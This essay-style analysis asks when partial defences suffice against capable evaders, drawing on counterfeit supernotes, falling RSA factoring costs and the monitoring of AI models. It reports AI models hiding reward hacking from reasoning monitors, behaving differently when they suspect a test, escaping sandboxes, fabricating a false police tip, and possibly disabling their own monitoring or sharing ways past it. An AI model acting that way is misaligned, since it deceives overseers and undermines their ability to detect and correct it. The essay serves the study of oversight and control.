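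The similarity of the copies also greatly helps the developer, because catching one copy provides evidence about all of them. The developer can then correct every copy, for instance by retraining the model or removing a tool from every agent. Police who arrest one counterfeiter learn little about the others, who remain free to continue. The same applies to products that share a model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), these are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so misbehaviour by one is a reason to examine the other.

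Catching one copy of a model may also be enough evidence to restrict all the copies temporarily. A developer would hesitate to ban all its human users because of one person's offence, but a temporary restriction on copies of a model punishes nobody. It does interrupt the work of people who rely on them. The false-alarm rate still matters, because a developer that suspended thousands of agents at every flag would soon stop trusting its monitor.

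### When a penalty hides the conduct

Retraining is the most obvious way to correct every copy at once, but a penalty in training changes whatever it can detect, which may not be the conduct itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, accidentally covered the model's written reasoning.

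Under the penalty, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, which made the penalty appear to work. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, according to passages quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

To see how this affects a monitor, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, as the signs did.

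| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

Shortcuts that a monitor could not have caught by reading only the reasoning roughly quadrupled, from 112 at the start to 459 at the end. Over the same period, a developer that counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

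Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts were about as common at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the fall in mentions, but the comparison doesn't show that it caused the rise in shortcuts. One small run also can't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

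Further training may repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for writing reasoning that was informative about their own output. Their method doesn't involve a monitor, so it gives the model no direct incentive to satisfy one. It helped all three models they tried it on, whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, including one that had been trained against a monitor. Researchers had degraded these models for the experiment, so it is too early to say how well the method would work on a leading commercial model.

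The Google result suggests that a developer should keep at least one check out of training and use it only to measure whether a correction worked. It also supports closing the gap directly where possible. If a model misuses access to a website, removing that access works however the model reasons about it. Retraining may still be necessary, because a model that does harm to complete a narrow task will probably find other gaps. But fewer flagged acts afterwards isn't enough to show that the retraining worked.

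### When the model suspects a test

A developer that has retrained a model would normally test it again. Anthropic's recent results look very good. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) covers the company's tests of whether its new model stays inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

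Part of this improvement could come from better recognition of tests. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In the banknote experiments, the people checking the notes knew they were being tested, so they probably caught more fakes than they would in a shop. In an alignment evaluation, the evader may recognise the test, and if it behaves better as a result, the measured rate of misconduct will be too low.

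Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, because a model that believes nothing is real may take risks it would avoid in ordinary use. In the hacking tests that reached real organisations, Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. A set-up mistake gave it access, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

How much this matters depends on how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic's investigators examined the models' internal computations. They found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts and 35 per cent of the Mythos 5.1 transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether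 the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

A rough calculation shows why the objection is important. Suppose suspicion affects the model's conduct in a share w of test scenarios, and that it behaves perfectly in all of them. The misconduct must then all come from the remaining scenarios, where its rate is

3.1% / (1 − w)

If w is 43 per cent, the rate without suspicion is 5.4 per cent, which would still be a big improvement on Mythos 5. If w is 96 per cent, the rate is 78 per cent. If suspicion makes the model more reckless, the rate without it could be below 3.1 per cent. The figures of 43, 96 and 3.1 per cent come from different tests, and a model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought, so none of these results is an estimate of the rate in real use. But the same test score could come from a nearly harmless model or a very dangerous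 one.

After the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of the test explains the improvement. Both explanations could be partly right.

A model that suspected it was being tested even in ordinary use might behave well there too. Its suspicion would then work rather like the hidden LoJack. Easily spotted cues that give a test away would undo this effect, so developers have good reason to make tests as realistic as they can. The random samples of past traffic suggested earlier would provide a comparison with real use.

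### A false tip and a two-month delay

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from real use and loosely supervised tests in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites or submitted sensitive forms it should have left alone. US government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

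One of these cases began on 18 July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip included an invented eyewitness account, according to Sinkewicz's *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (2026). It ended up as spam and seems to have done little damage, but Anthropic took more than two months to discover it, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

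The model needed no skill to get the tip past oversight, because no check stopped it. An overseer who eventually finds such an act can count it as a detection, but the model may have repeated it many times by then. Response time runs from the start of an evasion to its correction, so it includes both the wait for the first detection and the time the developer then needs for a fix.

Suppose all copies of a model together make A attempts a day, the monitor blocks the attempts it detects, and the developer needs T days after the first detection to correct every copy. The expected number of successes is then

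(1 − d)/d + (1 − d)AT

where the first term covers the time before the first detection and the second covers the time until the fix. With 200 attempts a day, the results are:

| Detection rate | Successes if the fix takes 1 day | Successes if the fix takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 297 | 6,039 |
| 10% | 189 | 5,409 |
| 50% | 101 | 3,001 |

At a detection rate of 1 per cent, the first detection comes after about half a day, so nearly all the successes in the right-hand column happen after the monitor has caught one attempt. Raising the detection rate to 10 per cent would prevent 630 of them. Reducing the time taken to fix the problem from 30 days to one would prevent more than 5,700, even if the detection rate stayed at 1 per cent.

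A developer can apply a quick fix without understanding why the model acted as it did. After finding the website incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This measure also stops harmless work, but it applies to every copy of the model at once and gives the developer time to investigate.

The first detection can take much longer than half a day if nobody is looking. Members of the US Congress, through the Office of Rep. Casar, noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest hacking incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that disclosure seems to have done more to prompt the review than Anthropic's own monitoring.

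Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search also missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August and which contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

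Because copies resemble one another, one incident was a good reason to search more widely for others. The search is weaker evidence that there were no more. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four known ones about 6 per cent of the time, and Claude was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models, so reviewer and evader may share blind spots. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

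Good records let a developer find an old incident, notify the people affected and correct every copy, but they can't undo what the model did in the meantime. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly separates monitoring after the fact from measures that block an act before it takes effect. Finding out late was embarrassing but tolerable for a false tip in a spam folder. When an act does serious damage the first time, a later correction comes too late to prevent it.

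## When partial defences are enough against a capable adversary

Partial defences let some evasion through and rely on its staying small, slow or expensive. A government, a rich company or an advanced AI system may be able to make it large, fast or cheap. Whether partial defences are enough against such an evader depends on six premises:

1. Harm adds up over many successes, and no single success is disastrous.
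2. Each attempt carries its own risk of detection.
3. The evader has a limited budget or a limited tolerance for failure.
4. Detection leads to correction before much more harm occurs.
5. Evasion stays expensive.
6. The evader has no equally harmful substitute.

The break-even condition assumes most of these, but they aren't equally important. If one success can be disastrous, it hardly helps that the defender would probably have caught the tenth attempt.

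### The supernote

In 1989 a cash handler at the central bank of the Philippines noticed something odd about a $100 note that turned out to be the first known supernote. Michael Merritt, testifying to the US Senate for the Secret Service, said the note's makers used the same printing methods as the US government, on paper with the right coloured fibres, a security thread and a watermark (*Statement of Michael Merritt*, 2006). New versions corrected the flaws that banks and police had used to recognise earlier ones.

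Supernotes made up only about $5.3 million, or 9 per cent, of the $61 million in counterfeits passed in the 2005 fiscal year, which is roughly $7 in supernotes for every $1 million of US currency in circulation. The U.S. Treasury Department's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (2006) reports that about $22 million in supernotes was passed and $50 million seized over 16 years.

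According to the National Research Council, supernotes made up 2.5 per cent of the value of counterfeits passed inside the United States and 82 per cent of the value passed abroad, although the foreign figures are unreliable. Cash handlers abroad generally check dollars more carefully, which seems to have stopped most of the cruder fakes but not the best counterfeiter's supernotes.

Police attention can't fully explain why such a capable producer passed so little. Large volumes do attract police, and the Secret Service's investigation covered more than 130 countries and led to more than 170 arrests. But over the same period the Secret Service seized more than $380 million in counterfeits from Colombia, so police attention evidently didn't stop Colombian counterfeiters from printing far more notes, though of lower quality.

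Banks also caught supernotes. The U.S. Treasury Department found that clerks abroad who examined notes by hand could detect even high-quality fakes. But Merritt said that supernotes often went unnoticed until they reached the Federal Reserve, though people needed only a little training to spot them. Detection at a bank comes too late to prevent the producer's first sale, but it lowers the price. VICE News describes a court document in which a buyer in Moscow paid $30,000 for supernotes with a face value of $80,000.

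A third possibility is that the producer never wanted to print more. *Swiss authorities question U.S. counterfeiting charges against North Korea* (Hall, 2007) reports that the Swiss federal police thought a press could print $50 million in supernotes within hours, as much as the authorities had seized in nearly two decades. The Swiss thought the producer could have circulated ten times as many without raising suspicion, and wrote that the small output "defies logic". The notes also appeared to be worth less than the machinery needed to make them. Someone who wanted cash for a few covert operations might print so few, but a business trying to maximise profit would not.

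Other estimates imply a larger business. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korean Counterfeiting of U.S. Currency* cites earnings of $15 million to $25 million a year. At the Moscow price, earning $15 million would require selling supernotes with a face value of $40 million a year, about nine times the average amount found. Either most supernotes escaped notice or the estimates are too high, which seems more likely because dollars held abroad regularly pass through banks that can detect supernotes.

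Policing and checks at banks probably kept supernotes from circulating for long, but neither explains why the producer printed so few. If the producer chose to print only a few, the low total is weak evidence of how well the dollar would have withstood a larger campaign.

### Who made them?

The US government blamed North Korea. Merritt said investigators had made definitive connections to the country and that police had caught North Korean officials passing large quantities of the counterfeits during the 1990s. North Korea has always denied involvement. The Swiss police doubted that a country whose banknote press dated from the 1970s, and whose own currency was poorly printed, could make such good copies. They agreed with other experts that only a government or government organisation was likely to have made them.

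After a ten-month investigation, the McClatchy newspapers called the evidence against North Korea "uncertain at best", according to an excerpt published by the Numismatic Bibliomania Society. The Congressional Research Service treats it as confirmed that North Korea passed supernotes, but not that it made them. This dispute also weakens the theory that the producer had limited aims, because it is hard to know what a producer wanted without knowing who it was.

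### What the supernote does to the premises

The case counts most clearly against the premise that harm adds up. Supernotes were too few to damage the US economy, but after small caches were found in Taiwan in 2004 and Peru in 2005, many banks and shops there refused all $100 notes. A few fakes can do great harm if they destroy trust in genuine notes, so a state that wanted to undermine the dollar might need to pass far fewer than one that wanted to make money.

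The counterfeit notes' risks of detection were only partly independent, because every note of one version had the same flaws. A bank could catch all of them if it knew those flaws and might miss all of them otherwise. Each new version then made the banks' knowledge out of date.

A state that produces counterfeits may care little about profit, as the National Research Council pointed out. Its distributors also risked little if caught, because the North Korean officials whom police arrested were diplomats and escaped prosecution. Ordinary counterfeiters can be just as hard to deter. Until Colombia made imprisonment mandatory in 2003, its courts used to convert counterfeiters' prison sentences into fines, and many of those arrested were repeat offenders.

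Defenders eventually took corrective action, mostly by means other than changing the banknote. The Secret Service trained about 7,800 bank and police staff in one year. Interpol asked printing companies not to sell sensitive supplies to North Korea. In September 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern. The bank's regulators froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks elsewhere cut ties with the country.

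New supernotes then became rare. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, a researcher who tracked them, counted two new appearances in 2006, one in 2008 and two in 2009, and VICE News reported no public discoveries after that. Greitens thought American enforcement might have made counterfeiting too risky and expensive, but she also raised the possibility that the producer had made its notes too good for anyone to recognise. The more secure $100 note of 2013 can't explain the change, because it came four years after the last appearances she counted.

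The supernote case therefore suggests that a currency can survive a very capable counterfeiter if other institutions check its notes and governments can put pressure on the people who distribute the counterfeits. It doesn't show that a state-backed evader will give up when evasion becomes unprofitable.

### Falling attack costs in cryptography

Cryptographers describe security in terms of an attacker's effort. RSA, a widely used kind of encryption, works because computers can easily multiply two large prime numbers but have great difficulty recovering them from the product. Anyone who recovers them can read the encrypted messages. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook estimates that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key for an ordinary cipher, which would take up to 2⁷⁴ guesses to find by trying every possibility.

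The best general method of factoring a large number N takes an amount of work that grows roughly in proportion to

exp[1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula leaves out some smaller terms, so its results are approximate.

| Length of key | Work compared with an 829-bit key |
|---|---|
| 829 bits, the record in 2020 | 1 |
| 862 bits | 2.6 times |
| 896 bits | 6.7 times |
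| 1,024 bits | 200 times |
| 2,048 bits | 230 billion times |

*RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that the 829-bit record took about 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. The computation ran on tens of thousands of machines for a few months. One of the researchers responsible told Scientific American that the 862-bit number would take about three times as much computing, close to the formula's prediction (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*).

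That number was factored in early September 2026. kjfriedo reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* that Eric Lu of the company Cognition did it with help from AI agents and GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. The record lasted 16 days. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) announced the factors of an 896-bit number, found with Claude on 19 September.

Claude had adapted existing software to run on GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the effort at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies about 1,100 GPUs running at once. By the formula, factoring the same number with the methods of 2020 would have taken about 18,000 core-years. A GPU costs much more than a processor core, so the financial saving was smaller than these figures suggest. Still, the job had become practical for a single researcher with access to enough machines.

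On the same equipment, breaking a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as long, or ten months. Some old systems still use keys of this length, and in November AI agents at Google DeepMind made them cheaper to attack (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. Breaking one with the methods used in September would take about a trillion GPU-years. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that monitors RSA's security, attributes the year's records to faster engineering rather than a mathematical break.

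A better mathematical method would be more dangerous, because it could make every key easier to attack, including those that now look safe. AI may also make such methods cheaper to find. According to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, Claude improved on the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, another widely used cipher, in about a week for about $100,000. *Is RSA broken?* reports that 21 cryptographers have formed a panel to assess reported breaks and calm false alarms.

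Evasion therefore stays difficult in cryptography only because defenders keep a huge margin and renew it. Doubling a key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits requires a little extra computing from honest users but multiplies the attacker's work by about a billion. AI developers have no comparable setting, because a safeguard that took a billion times as long to get past would probably also block much legitimate work.

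Without such a margin, when a safeguard was last tested matters as much as the result. Suppose a way past a model's safeguards costs $14,000 to find today, and better tools halve that cost every six months. The cost will fall below $300 in less than three years unless the developer strengthens the safeguards. Stronger protection can't always secure what was exposed earlier, because an attacker can save an encrypted file now and decrypt it once that becomes affordable.

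### Open models as substitutes

When euro notes appeared in 2002, Bulgarian counterfeiters who had been copying dollars began to copy euros. Fewer counterfeit dollars came from Bulgaria as a result, though better policing may explain part of the fall, since American police had just opened an office there. The switch to euros reduced the harm to Americans, but total harm fell by less than the drop in counterfeit dollars would imply.

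To estimate how much harm a safeguard really prevents, let H be the harm that deterred evaders would have done, s the share of them who switch to a substitute, and e the harm they then do as a fraction of what they would have done before. The net harm prevented is

H(1 − se)

If 60 per cent of adversaries switch to a substitute that lets them do 80 per cent as much harm, and the rest give up, the safeguard prevents 52 per cent of the harm. It prevents none if they all switch to something equally harmful.

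For people who want to misuse AI, the most important substitutes for closed models are open-weight models, the best of which are currently some months behind the best closed ones. This lag makes no difference for a long-established ability, such as writing a convincing scam email, because open models already have it. For a new and dangerous ability, safeguards on closed models delay misuse by roughly the length of that lag.

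Suppose the delay is six months and a closed model first becomes able to help with some harmful task in January. Good safeguards would keep that help out of most people's reach until about July. Those months can be very valuable if software companies use them to repair their products, or governments use them to prepare for an outbreak. If nobody uses them, most of the harm still happens, but later. The delay could shrink if rivals copy closed models on a large scale, so defences against copying help protect the time that other safeguards provide.

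A developer can therefore meet a safety target for its own model while the danger to the public hardly changes. Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their safety case. They say that releasing one would need a different argument, for instance that its benefits to society's defences would offset the danger.

### The case against relying on an adversary's limits

Security engineers learn to distrust the argument that nobody would go to so much trouble, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the designer overlooked. From this point of view, the six premises are mostly guesses about the attacker, and a good defence should work even if those guesses are wrong.

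The banknote record supports this view. For over a century, American notes relied on printing methods that counterfeiters were thought unable to obtain, until one counterfeiter obtained them. Defenders estimate an adversary's limits from the adversaries they have already caught, and the most capable ones are the least likely to be caught. If no new supernotes appear, the producer may have stopped or may have become undetectable.

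The objection is even stronger for AI systems. Counterfeiters are human and improve over years, so investigators can draw on long experience of what people will risk and how they get caught. But a new model may have abilities its developer hasn't discovered, and it may behave better when it suspects a test. A developer could measure a high detection rate on ten successive models and learn little about the eleventh, if it is the first that can recognise and avoid the monitor.

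Partial defences might even increase the danger. If a developer releases a model only because it has safeguards, the public is exposed to whatever gets past them. A 95 per cent detection rate reduces harm compared with releasing the same model without safeguards, but not compared with withholding it.

Some AI researchers therefore want mathematical guarantees. A guarantee would need a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise specification of what the AI system must not bring about, and a proof that the system's actions meet the specification in every case the model allows. Unlike tests, which cover only the cases someone tried, such a proof would hold however clever or determined the evader was.

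Advanced AI could also make the approach more practical. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but a simple program can check one, much as anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by division. So overseers could accept a proof from an AI system they didn't trust. If this worked on a large scale, overseers would no longer have to be as clever as the system they oversee.

### What a guarantee leaves out

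The main reply is that a guarantee covers only what somebody has specified. An inspector who checked a banknote against a list of its visible features might pass a supernote, because the supernote has nearly all of them. The inspector wants to know who printed the note, but that isn't on the list. "Do not help anyone make a weapon" is much harder to express in mathematics than "do not write outside this area of memory". A correct proof about the wrong specification could also leave people more confident than they should be.

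The model of the world can also be wrong. A proof that a program never sends data over a network may not hold for the machine running it, if the hardware behaves in ways the model omits. Proofs about biology, markets or human persuasion would need models that nobody yet has. Even in cryptography, proofs usually show only that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving some problem. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the guarantee for RSA depends on an assumption about how much effort an attacker would need.

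Defenders of partial measures also point out that perfect detection isn't available for banknotes or for AI. If a system will be used anyway, a monitor that catches half of all sabotage attempts is much better than none.

That last reply is weaker than it looks, because the impossibility of perfect detection justifies partial defences only where some failures are acceptable. If one failure would be intolerable, we could just as well conclude that nobody should deploy the system. The argument therefore still depends on whether harm accumulates across failures.

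A system can combine guarantees with partial defences. Guarantees look most useful for small, well-defined parts of a system, such as the software that decides which files an agent can open. If a proof shows that an agent can't reach the controls of its own monitor, the agent can't switch the monitor off, even if the monitor is imperfect in other ways. Partial defences would still have to deal with harmful requests and other behaviour that nobody can specify exactly.

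### Five kinds of misuse and misconduct

The premises hold better for some kinds of evasion than for others. The entries below are judgements, and some could change as models improve.

| | Harm adds up | Separate risks | Limited budget or tolerance | Timely correction | Lasting cost | No equal substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Mass copying of a model | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
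| Weapons misuse by novices | No | Partly | Yes | Only for long projects | Partly | For a time |
| Sabotage by a model | Sometimes | Often not | Unknown | If the damage is reversible | Unknown | Unknown |
| Theft of model weights | No | Partly | Not for states | No | Partly | Yes |

Fraud fits most of the argument. A swindler needs many victims, cares about profit and loses money when a developer bans accounts faster than they pay for themselves. But writing scam messages doesn't require the best model, so swindlers can switch to another one. Safeguards will keep a developer's own service from being a convenient tool for fraud, but most of the protection for victims has to come from banks, telephone companies and others who can interrupt the payment.

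Partial defences are best suited to stopping mass copying of a model's abilities, since a copier needs huge numbers of exchanges and each one is worth little. A rich company can spend more than most fraudsters, but it could also spend the money on developing the abilities itself, so safeguards only need to make copying a worse investment than honest research. The benefit will be greater if several leading developers protect their models at once, because copiers can switch to another developer's model.

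Weapons misuse fails the first premise, because a single success could kill many people. Partial defences can still work if the project is long, because each step gives the developer another chance to notice. Clymer and colleagues use this in their safety case by counting only attempts that take a novice more than two weeks, and by assuming that the developer can correct a failure within a month. Neither assumption covers a specialist who lacks only one piece of information. The argument is also weaker when an open model can give the same help.

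Partial defences are reasonable against slow, reversible sabotage by a model, but they are not enough against an act that would stop people from correcting the model afterwards. A model that slightly weakens thousands of pieces of research has to avoid detection every time, and its overseers can usually repeat the work once they find out. A model that disables its own monitoring may need to succeed only once. Copies of one model can also share a way past the same monitor, and nobody knows how much failure a misaligned model would tolerate.

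Stealing a model's weights is the hardest case. A thief who succeeds once has the whole model and can remove its safeguards and make unlimited copies. Detecting the theft the next day may identify the thief but won't bring the weights back. A state that wanted them might spend far more than any criminal could justify. The premise about substitutes holds, since nothing on the open market equals the best closed model, but that makes the theft more worthwhile.

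A developer can sometimes change such a case so that more of the premises hold. Suppose a large model's weights take up one terabyte, and the developer physically limits unexplained traffic out of its data centre to one gigabyte a day. Copying all the weights would then take about 1,000 days, and each day would bring another chance of detection. The same idea applies to sabotage if no single agent can make an irreversible change without someone else's approval. These limits must be hard to evade, so they are good candidates for mathematical proof.

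### When partial defences are not enough

If the premises fail and the developer can't restore them, it has three options left: remove the dangerous capability from the model, restrict access to people it has vetted, or not deploy the model.

Removing a capability, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, doesn't depend on catching anyone. It also holds up better than the other measures if the model is stolen, because the stolen copy lacks the capability too. But someone with the weights may be able to train it back in, and a capable model might infer the missing knowledge from what remains. Dangerous and useful knowledge also overlap, so removing enough virology to keep the model from helping an attacker may make it useless to a vaccine researcher.

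Restricting access to vetted users keeps the capability available to some of the people who need it. This resembles the controls on banknote presses and inks, which kept the equipment and materials from nearly all counterfeiters but evidently not from the maker of the supernote. Vetting wrongly rejects some people instead of wrongly blocking some requests, and researchers without a well-known employer may find it hard to qualify. A criminal can also steal or rent a vetted user's account, so the developer still needs to monitor how the accounts are used.

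Refusing to deploy a model gives the strongest protection against misuse by customers, but it gives up all the benefits of deployment. It doesn't protect against theft of the weights, or against sabotage if the developer still uses the model internally. Someone else may also release a similar model. If the model's existence is itself dangerous, the developer would have to avoid training it or delete the weights.

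An invented example shows how the choice depends on the damage from one success. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $500 million a year with partial defences, $350 million with restricted access and $300 million without the dangerous capability. The yearly chance of a successful attack is 2 per cent, 0.2 per cent and 0.05 per cent respectively. Subtracting the expected damage from the benefits gives:

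| Damage from one success | Partial defences | Restricted access | Capability removed | Not deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | **$480m** | $348m | $300m | 0 |
| $10 billion | $300m | **$330m** | $295m | 0 |
| $100 billion | −$1,500m | $150m | **$250m** | 0 |
| $1 trillion | −$19,500m | −$1,650m | −$200m | **0** |

The best choice, in bold, changes with every row because the benefits stay the same while the expected damage grows. With different figures, removing the capability might be better than restricted access in every row, or neither might be the best choice in any row. For the largest dangers, the result depends almost entirely on small probabilities that nobody can measure well. If the true chance of an attack under restricted access were 1 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, the expected result in the $100 billion row would fall from a gain of $150 million to a loss of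 $650 million.
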